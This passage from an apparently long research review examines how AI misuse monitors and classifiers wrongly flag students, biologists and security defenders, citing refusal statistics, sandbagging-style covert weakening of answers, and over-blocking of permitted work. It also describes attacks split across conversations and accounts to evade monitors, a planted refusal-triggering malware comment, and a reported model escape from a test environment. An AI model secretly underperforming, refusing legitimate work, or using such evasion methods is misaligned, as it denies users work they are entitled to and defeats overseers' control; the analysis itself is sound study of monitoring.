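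Other studies that control for wording reach similar conclusions. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes relied mainly on trigger words and on the phrasing of instructions in malicious prompts. Removing these patterns from the test prompts cut accuracy on a small Google model from at least 98.6% to between 8% and 37%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is somewhat more favourable. Its probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another, which may be why this false positive rate is so much higher than Schwarz's 1.2%.

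### Benign look-alikes over several turns

The closest published test to the penetration tester's situation is part of the Gemini study. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with Gemini models that read the text and judged it directly. They used synthetic cybersecurity conversations that imitate attacks whose malicious purpose emerges only over several turns, except that in these conversations no such purpose emerges. They also used short security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

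| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Multi-turn look-alikes flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Ten-token windows, the chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
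| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

The attention probe, which learns which tokens should count most in the average, flagged the fewest look-alikes in the table but missed over a third of the attacks. Leaving aside the linear probe with mean pooling, which did badly on attacks, every monitor that flagged fewer look-alikes also missed more attacks. Probes therefore seem to make a similar trade-off to the text monitors, and there is no clear sign that they separate attacks from look-alikes better.

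The set of look-alikes is also small, probably 61 conversations, since every rate for it is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the chosen probe flagged seven of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged eight. With so few conversations, the chosen probe's true rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

The synthetic attacks are easier to recognise than a careful decomposition attack because their last few requests are openly harmful, and a monitor can do well by detecting those requests. This would not work if the attacker made every question look innocent, and that is the kind of attack that the conversations of students and researchers most resemble.

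How Google chose the threshold also affects these numbers. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security conversations. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, so a monitor should almost never flag ordinary users, but could acceptably flag a harmless security question now and then. A false positive on a harmless security conversation therefore counts one twenty-fifth as much as one on an ordinary prompt. However, the data used to choose the threshold contained no harmless security conversations, so false positives on them did not affect the threshold. Their weight affected only the overall score that the researchers used to compare monitors.

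With the weight for missed attacks cut from 5 to 1, the chosen design flagged only 1.6% of the look-alikes, probably one conversation, but missed 39% of the multi-turn attacks instead of 26%. The study contributed to probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini, although Google may use different weights there.

Other work on probes is less relevant here. *NeuroFilter* (2026) measures how activations shift from turn to turn to catch users who gradually coax private data out of an AI agent, for example in insurance. It reports few flags on benign conversations, although with one model a benign conversation stayed flagged for its first eight to ten turns. An innocent question about an insurance policy probably looks less like an attack than a virologist's question does. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improves probes by adding a short classification instruction after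 the user's message, but it tested only single messages and describes any extension to longer conversations as conjecture.

None of these studies tested a probe on real students, novelists or security staff whose questions escalate over many turns. Google's synthetic security conversations come closest.

### What Anthropic found on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report figures from real use of a system meant to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

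Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million queries, that is 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 flagged, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The probe's threshold was deliberately low, since a wrong escalation to the second stage only uses some computing time.

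Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original version of its classifiers. The improvement looks smaller against their own implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production queries. Two later systems without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the system with one. These figures come from different periods, and the systems guarded different models, so the gap may not mean much. But they give no reason to think that the probe reduced false positives. The clear benefits were that the system with the probe needed about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage system without one, and that professional testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per thousand attempts.

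Nobody checked which flagged queries were misuse, so 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is probably close to that, though, because even if 1 in 10,000 queries were misuse, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

In an earlier comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of a probe and two text classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe was nearly as good as the better classifier at stopping attacks. Despite the equal refusal rates on WildChat, it flagged more benign scientific requests, though they don't report how many more.

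### Why a low overall rate can hide a high one

The overall false-positive rate is an average over all benign users, weighted by how much each group uses the service. If a group accounts for a share *s* of benign conversations, then

overall rate = *s* × group's rate + (1 − *s*) × everyone else's rate

Suppose a service has a million benign conversations, 5,000 of them from working biologists, and its monitor wrongly flags 500, or 0.05%. If 400 of those flags fall on the biologists, 8% of their conversations are flagged, compared with about 0.01% of everyone else's. A biologist's conversation is then about 800 times as likely to be flagged, and a biologist who has ten conversations a week has about a 57% chance of being flagged at least once that week, if the errors are independent.

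The group's rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of conversations. For these biologists the limit is 10%. For a group that produces one conversation in 2,000, the limit is 100%, so an overall rate of 0.05% would be compatible with flagging all of that group's conversations.

A small group of prompts has little effect on a probe's overall false positive rate. The chosen Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions made up 1% of benign traffic, the overall rate would be 0.76%. If the probe's rate on security questions then doubled, the overall rate would rise only to 0.83%, and a team might mistake the change for noise.

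A random sample of benign conversations would not reveal such errors because it contains too few people from small groups, just as it contains too few look-alikes. A provider has to collect benign conversations from each small group deliberately, much as Google had security experts curate and label its short, harmless security questions.

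## Does tracking a user across conversations help or hurt benign users?

The monitors described so far score each conversation without considering the user's earlier activity, and an attacker can exploit this by asking every question in a new conversation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets and had split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

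Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a harmful request across conversations helps attackers. They broke two goals, a phishing kit and a homemade incendiary weapon, into steps and tried them on nine commercial models. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh conversation. Splitting made no meaningful difference on two of the nine models.

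Providers have a good reason to keep evidence about a user from one conversation to the next. This could help benign users, because a provider that can wait for more evidence does not have to act on one odd conversation. It could also hurt them, because the provider's mistakes about a user carry over into later conversations, and because harmless facts can add up until they look suspicious.

### How false flags add up over an account's lifetime

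Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of benign conversations and its errors are independent. A benign user who has 300 conversations, about one every working day for a little over a year, has a chance of at least one wrong flag of

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

On a service with a million such users, about 139,000 would have a flag on their record. If 1 user in 10,000 were a misuser, at most 100 of the flagged users would be misusers, so an earlier flag would be very weak evidence of misuse.

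Waiting for several flags helps benign users a lot. The chance of two or more wrong flags in 300 conversations is about 1%, and the chance of three or more is about 0.05%. This is presumably part of why OpenAI looks more closely at accounts that have collected enough flags.

The calculation assumes that every user has the same chance of being flagged in every conversation. A virologist whose subject triggers the monitor in 1% of her conversations has about a 58% chance of getting at least three flags over the same 300 conversations, more than 1,000 times the chance for an ordinary user. Requiring three flags therefore protects people who are flagged by accident but does little for people whose work triggers the monitor.

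### A list of capabilities that can only grow

Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, tracks which components of an attack a user has obtained, rather than counting flags. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the chatbot's side of the conversation and marks each component the user obtained. Magnet combines the results from all of a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays marked once it has been obtained. It flags the user when the marked components include a set fraction of those needed for any one attack.

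Suppose phishing needs a form that captures passwords, code that sends email, a deceptive email template and instructions for hosting a page. A user's sessions might produce these answers:

| Session | Password form | Email code | Email template | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | yes | no | no | no |
| April | no | no | no | no |
| June | no | yes | no | no |
| Merged list | yes | yes | no | no |

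The user has two of the four components, so a provider that flags anyone with at least half of them would flag him. He might be preparing a fraud, or he might be a web developer who built a login page in March and added password-reset emails in June.

Parts of Magnet's design should help benign users. It ignores what the user writes, so a pasted phishing email or alarming wording has no direct effect, and a refusal should add nothing to the list because the user obtained nothing. A reviewer can also check the reason for a flag, which is the set of components the user has. But an honest explanation has no effect either, because Isak and Dressman ignore stated purposes on principle.

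They tested three monitors on 336 scenarios and reported precision, recall and F1, but no false-positive rate. Magnet had a recall of 75.0% and an F1 of 84.0%, which implies a precision of about 95%. They call the test set balanced, and all the published figures fit an even split into 168 attacks and 168 benign cases. On that assumption, the numbers of wrong flags follow:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Benign cases flagged (inferred) |
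|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

Keeping history raised recall by about 30 points and roughly doubled the wrong flags, from three to six, although a difference that small could easily be chance. With six wrong flags in 168 cases (3.6%), Magnet's true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Pramod and colleagues' objection to F1 also applies here. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, if 1 user in 10,000 were an attacker, only about 0.2% of the flagged users would be attackers.

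The benign cases came from WildChat and from failed attacks. An attack counted as a success if it obtained at least half of the points on a list of components, so some of the "benign" cases may be attackers who got only a few components. The labels and Magnet's score therefore measure nearly the same thing, the share of components collected. The test shows that Magnet can recover that share from scattered sessions, but not that it can distinguish a security teacher from a scammer.

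Isak and Dressman also mixed benign sessions into the attackers' histories to see whether this would hide the attacks, and found little effect. They did not lengthen the histories of benign users. They argue that benign sessions add nothing to the list, which is true of conversations about recipes but not of a security course, where each week's session may produce a new component.

A simple model shows how much the length of a user's history matters. Suppose an attack has five components, and a benign security student has a 1% chance per session of producing any given one, independently of the others.

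| Sessions so far | Chance of having a given component | Flagged if three of five are enough | Flagged only with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 26% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 74% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.9% | 78% |

The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If a system never removes entries from a user's list, anyone who has some chance of producing each component will eventually produce them all and be flagged. Requiring more components only delays the flag. A student who isn't flagged in her first term may be flagged in her third year, even if she asks the same kinds of questions throughout.

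Isak and Dressman make the list permanent because patient attackers spread their work over time and hide it among ordinary requests. But their test attacks needed only three or five sessions. A benign defender would usually take far longer to collect the same components, and the merged list doesn't record that difference. The method would allow a provider to store a date with each component and treat five components collected in a week differently from five collected over three years, though this would miss some patient attackers. Isak and Dressman also suggest different settings for different organisations, which would help a tester who works through her firm's account more than a student with a personal one.

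### Keeping only the most suspicious messages

Another approach is to keep a short extract of each user's history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, store the 30 prompts that a classifier rated most harmful, however long ago the user sent them. With each new request, a second model uses the stored prompts to classify the user as harmful or not. Once a user is classified as harmful, their later requests get no answer.

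The extract raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a version of Llama Guard trained for the task. False positives still rose sharply for every classifier when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts, presumably because this made them harder to tell from benign users.

The benign users in this test resembled real students more than people who chat about cooking would. The researchers made these users' prompts by splitting up questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge mentioned earlier, and counted them as safe because Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the original questions. But Glukhov and colleagues had treated some WMDP questions as forbidden, so a student who asks one would count as benign in this study and as an attacker in theirs.

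Storing only a user's most suspicious prompts also makes a benign user look worse over time. Suppose the system stores 30 prompts per user, and 2% of a biology student's prompts look suspicious out of context. After 100 prompts, two of the 30 stored ones look suspicious. After about 1,500, all 30 do, and the judge receives none of the 1,470 ordinary ones. The simulated users in the test had at most 400 prompts, so the test did not cover histories this long.

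The same dependence on length appears in *Let Them Steal* (2026), a defence against people who copy a model by questioning it in bulk. Its score also builds up as a user asks more questions, and the test included simulated heavy users such as a student cramming definitions for an exam. None of them triggered the defence, but the exam student's 95th-percentile score was 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6. These sessions had 50 queries, which limits the part of the score that grows with time to 0.07. If the same formula applied to 100 queries, that part could reach 0.14, and the extra 0.07 could push the student's score over the threshold.

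### When the monitor compares accounts with one another

Tracking a single account fails if the attacker uses several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such an attack on cybersecurity tasks, and an ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. Their answer is a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request a suspicion score.
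2. The system turns the conversation so far into an embedding and places it in the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. If the new request is suspicious in itself, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious entries, a language model reads them together and either allows or refuses the request.

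The researchers hid 50 attacks in ordinary traffic and varied how much of that traffic there was.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
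| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that keeping history can help benign users. To catch 85% of the attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse twice as many benign conversations. A provider with a fixed target for catching attacks could therefore refuse fewer benign conversations by comparing accounts. If it instead used the improvement to catch more attacks, as in the fourth row, benign users would be no better off.

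Even the better false-positive rates are high. In the researchers' example of 272 attack conversations among 27,200 benign ones, a rate of 1.47% means the monitor refuses about 400 benign conversations. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, while the false-positive rate is per conversation. A benign developer with 20 conversations would therefore have about a 26% chance of at least one refusal if the errors were independent.

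The attacks in this study were agents solving capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The policy that the researchers gave their monitors forbids the exploit tasks in these exercises and permits defensive work. The researchers say they chose this rule to have realistic material and are not claiming that models should refuse capture-the-flag tasks. But universities teach with these exercises, so the 65.8% partly measures how well the monitor finds people doing their coursework. The benign traffic came from coding agents and web chats, and the researchers do not describe any security students among it.

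Clustering requests across accounts also creates a risk for benign users that monitoring each account separately does not. Suppose thirty students on a security course work on the same exercise from separate accounts. Their requests are similar, each mildly suspicious, and fall into the same few clusters. The thirtieth student might get a refusal because of what the other 29 had asked, and nothing in her own conversation would explain it.

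Six people tested the monitor by attacking it for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false positives. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the model only the most suspicious entries. They do not report how much this lowered the false positive rate, and a class working on one exercise would still produce many entries that are not exact duplicates.

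### Ordinary users who move together

The most thorough study of this problem, Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), concerns model copying, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Copiers spread their requests over many accounts, so a detector has to look for groups of accounts whose questions are unusual in the same way. Khilar points out that ordinary users form such groups too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector can notice a copying campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

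Khilar turns this into a bound. Let α be the highest share of campaign-free weeks in which the provider will accept a false alarm. Let π be the share of campaign-free weeks that contain a benign group whose questions follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. The detector's power, the share of campaign weeks in which it raises an alarm, then satisfies

power ≤ α / π

A week with the campaign looks exactly like a week with the matching benign group, so the detector fires equally often in both. Weeks with the benign group make up a share π of all campaign-free weeks, so they alone cause false alarms in a share π × power of campaign-free weeks. That share cannot exceed α, so power is at most α/π.

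If a matching class deadline occurs in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of campaign-free weeks, the detector can catch the campaign in at most 5% of its weeks. To catch it in 80% of them, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 16% of campaign-free weeks. Benign groups get this protection only if they appear often. If the deadline fell in one week out of 200, the detector could flag the class every time and still stay within the 1% limit on false alarms.

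The argument assumes that the benign group matches the campaign exactly and is independent of the rest of the week's traffic, and real groups will match less well. But nothing in it is specific to copying, so it should apply equally to the students in the security class, as a group version of the look-alike ceiling on single conversations.

Khilar tested the detectors on WildChat, using hashed IP addresses in place of accounts. Some simulated groups imitated legitimate customers by running through GSM8K, a public set of school math problems that developers use to test models. The main detector fired in 79–80% of the weeks with such a group, about as often as for real copying. On 17 later weeks that Khilar held out until the design was final, it fired in 87–88%. Groups that ran through a much broader test set triggered it in only 2–7% of weeks. This suggests that the detector responds to concentration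 on one subject, which a class with a deadline also shows. Khilar concludes that the detector finds groups that shift topic together, whatever their reason.

Khilar's figures for ordinary weeks look much better. The main detectors raised false alarms in just under 2% of the later weeks, against an intended 1%. Even so, a quarter of the simulated runs without any campaign had a false alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar estimates that one of the detectors would flag about 160 benign accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts. About 8% of benign accounts would be flagged within a year if the errors fell at random, but they would more likely fall repeatedly on the same teams and classes. Coordination among ordinary users also roughly doubled between the two periods Khilar studied, which is one reason thresholds learned from past data can fail.

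A second check can fail in the same way. Khilar simulated a provider that slows down a flagged group at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts, as it would if one person controlled them all. The check detected campaigns that moved their work, but it also gave a false positive in 82–98% of runs on a benign team that shared a queue of tasks and passed work to whichever member was free.

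Tracking by IP address also makes everyone behind a shared address look like one user. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by address, device or payment method in future, because attackers can open new accounts more easily than they can change those. At a university, linking by address could merge a whole class into one user. In the growing-list model above, thirty students with ten sessions each would become one user with 300 sessions. The probability of a flag would rise from under 1% for each student to nearly 100% for the group.

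### What an innocent history is worth

A long record could in principle clear a user as well as incriminate them. The pharmacology student's questions about nerve agents look less suspicious alongside two years of questions about kidneys, dosage and exam technique. The three misuse monitors make little use of this kind of evidence. Magnet stores only the components a user has obtained, and the other two show their judges the most suspicious entries.

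The designers leave out the ordinary material because, if a harmless history lowered a user's score, attackers would create one by mixing in harmless requests. How much this would hinder them depends on the attack. In Khilar's experiments, when half of a copying campaign's prompts were ordinary, the copied model learned a quarter to a half less, because those prompts taught it nothing. An attacker who needs five answers loses almost nothing by asking a hundred harmless questions around them. An innocent history is therefore decent evidence against bulk copying but weak evidence against a small decomposition attack, which is the kind that students' and researchers' questions resemble.

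Giving a model the whole history does not solve the problem either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that read one session at a time with one that read every message from all sessions in order. Both lost about half their recall on attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions, even though the full record easily fit in the model's input. A monitor that kept 50 selected fragments lost less recall. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two parts, and used only Claude models as judges.

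Azarafrooz's benchmark separates two kinds of benign user that the other studies tend to mix. It reports false alarms separately for clean histories and for histories that contain realistic look-alikes from the same line of work as the attacks. For an assistant that handles a company's software releases, for example, the look-alikes are other release work, and a written policy for that role determines which cases are violations. A general-purpose chatbot has no such role to check a user against, so its provider would have to decide what a normal year of questions looks like for a chemist or a crime writer.

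## What do false positives cost students, researchers, writers and defenders?

Most published evidence on the harm from false positives concerns the mildest kind, in which a user gets a weaker answer or none. The best evidence from real work is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 requests to chatbots from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professional hackers attack them. All the students were doing authorised defensive work, so any refusal was a mistake.

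### Student defenders in a competition

The researchers, at the data and testing company Scale AI, studied three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The overall rate of 12.2% includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional as well as plain refusals.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (tightening a computer's security settings) | 43.8% |
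| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and stated authorisation | 50.0% |

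The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained attack vocabulary as one that didn't. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but students wrote both for their own purposes, so part of the gap may reflect differences in what they asked for. Some of the groups are also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 120 requests with attack vocabulary, about 135 with stated authorisation and only about ten with both. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both is therefore probably five refusals out of ten.

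The refusal counts are also too high. The researchers' software searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. When three people checked 200 replies, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software had counted 50%. Their judgments matched the software's on 80% of the replies, which implies that about 35 of the 100 replies it counted as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed about five. The software's phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain, so the error may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis more than the rate for log analysis.

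Saying they were authorised didn't help the students and may have hurt them. Students might mention their authorisation mostly when a request sounds alarming, so the researchers tested the effect by having the mentions removed. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In their example, a student wanted a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a competition team. Llama refused the original request but fully answered a version that called the competition a "challenge" and didn't mention training a team.

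This test is less conclusive than it looks. Campbell and colleagues write that they rephrased the refused requests. If they reran only those, the refusal rate could not rise, and it could fall even without rephrasing, because a model that refuses a borderline request once may answer it the second time. Rerunning the refused requests with their original wording would have shown how much of the drop came from asking again.

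Campbell (2026) adds in a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help respond to an attack already under way. This benefit disappeared when the student used attack vocabulary or mentioned authorisation.

These rates measure the answering model's refusals of single messages, not a monitor's flags on whole conversations, so they can't stand in for the false-positive rates in the earlier sections. All three models are also old. The reason for the refusals probably carries over, though. A classifier given only an embedding of the request predicted refusals well (AUC 0.827), while one given only the keyword and authorisation labels did little better than chance (0.572). The models seem to react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful ones, as defensive requests naturally are. The refusal twins of Pramod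 and colleagues suggest that a wrong refusal can also raise a monitor's score later in the conversation.

The study also does not show how the refusals affected the students. It describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but reports no result. Rewording a refused question may take a student only a minute, but the student could lose a server in that time. Campbell and colleagues did not test any AI agents, but they expect refusals to do more harm when agents respond to attacks autonomously, because there may be nobody to rephrase the request. Such agents often start with an instruction that they are authorised to analyse threats, which might make the problem worse.

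### Security work on Claude Fable 5

Newer evidence on security work consists mostly of individual reports. Many concern Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that send certain requests to a weaker Claude model and notify the user. The security expert Katie Moussouris reported, according to a developer's link blog (Willison, 2026), that researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones, and that it refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues".

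OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* includes an anonymous Reddit user's complaint that the safeguards caught every question they asked during ordinary software security research. Nobody can check how typical that is. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic agrees that many of these blocks hit harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through.

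A later post from Anthropic gives a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, which makes it easier to sort complaints:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding from antivirus software, should always trigger a block.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development. Anthropic blocks it on purpose until it can better identify legitimate users.
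- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign work includes debugging, incident response, reverse-engineering malware, certifications and education. Anthropic describes any block here as a likely false positive.

By this list, blocking the penetration tester from the earlier example would be intended, even though she has a contract, while blocking a student revising for a security certificate would be a false positive. Neither would get an answer. The request that Moussouris described probably counts as low-risk work, since the flaws in the open-source code were already known.

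The rate of wrong blocks rose in July. Anthropic had suspended the model on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. When Anthropic restored access on 1 July, it added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

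In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to the wait of several business days, the identity check and the loss of any data-retention exemption. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download and run, and reports that it confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. This is one angry account, but it describes the kind of work that Anthropic puts on its benign list.

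### Answers that are weaker without notice

A user who can see that a request was blocked can reword it, ask another model or do the work by hand. One of Fable 5's safeguards briefly took that choice away. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, according to the system card, the model would deliberately give less effective help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user.

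Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million. Almost all of them would come from people who build or study AI. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in secret to the best models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about scientists who use AI to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, because part of their work is AI development.

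The critics objected mainly to the policy and the secrecy, and none of them showed that the classifier had flagged the wrong requests. But a false positive does more harm when the provider weakens its answers secretly. An engineer who gets a poor answer and doesn't know why may conclude that her method is bad, or build on the flawed answer. She also can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about, so the provider learns of fewer mistakes.

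Anthropic apologised within a day and promised to make the intervention visible. Tech Jacks Solutions dates the change to 11 June and says software using the model now receives a code when a request is refused, so automated systems can detect the refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, though the people flagged will now know.

### When a refusal slows the response to an attack

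Delay matters most during a break-in. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals slow defenders down while attackers choose models that don't refuse. His main example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco writes that this delayed its response.

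He tells the story second-hand and doesn't say how long the delay was. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because its business is running such models. A hospital or town council would probably have gone back to reading logs by hand.

Attackers do bear some of this penalty, contrary to Bianco's claim. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, and the people who held them had chosen a monitored model over the alternatives. But the same refusal harms a defender more, because an attacker can prepare for weeks and switch models when one refuses, while a defender may have only an hour.

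Attackers have also tried to trigger refusals. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the security company ESET found a malicious script containing the comment "I want to make nuclear weapon. Help me …", which has no effect on how the script runs. ESET believes that the group behind it, which usually targets transport and energy companies, wanted the comment to make AI tools stop analysing the rest of the script. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker.

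The report doesn't show that the trick worked on any particular AI tool. It is plausible, though, because in the prompt-injection test described earlier, monitors that rated content often flagged innocent conversations that contained a malicious instruction. An analyst who pastes the script into a chatbot might lose the analysis and also be flagged for a sentence the attacker wrote. The comment takes the attacker almost no effort to add, so a provider that reacts to alarming text lets strangers create false positives for its users.

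### Biologists

Biology has better measurements than the complaints about Fable 5. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three research requests. Each set asks for the same computer-based protein design task with three different targets: a human protein with no known biosecurity concern, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from an organism or toxin in the most tightly controlled group. For example, the three requests in one set ask for a protein that binds to EGFR (a human receptor), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. The researchers sent all 141 requests to 19 models five times each, and three AI judges classified the replies.

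Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. These are not false-positive rates, because two-thirds of the requests involve targets that a provider might reasonably restrict. But refusing all 94 of those requests every time would produce a rate of only 66.7%, so the strictest model must also have refused at least 84% of the harmless third.

Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this ability with Youden's *J*, which here amounts to the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests, so the drop must have come from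 refusing more harmless ones.

These refusals probably resemble a monitor's flags more closely than those in the Scale study. Of the Anthropic models' refusals, 99.8% had the same policy reason, and the researchers take this as a sign that the refusals came from the service around the model, not from case-by-case reasoning. However, the requests are still single messages generated from databases.

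When a laboratory uses AI to run a chain of design programs, one refused step stops the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues cite another test in which three of six leading models refused every protein design task. They also found that half of the 18 leading models gave partial, hedged help with dual-use requests, which a count of refusals would miss. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that companies are also delaying public access to AI agents that use biological design tools. Some researchers therefore lose access before any classifier screens their questions.

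The August update to Fable 5 removed most of the fallbacks for everyday health and classroom questions. Anthropic states that the model still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because its safeguards block dual-use subjects such as virology. Virologists therefore get Opus 5 where historians get Fable 5, regardless of intent.

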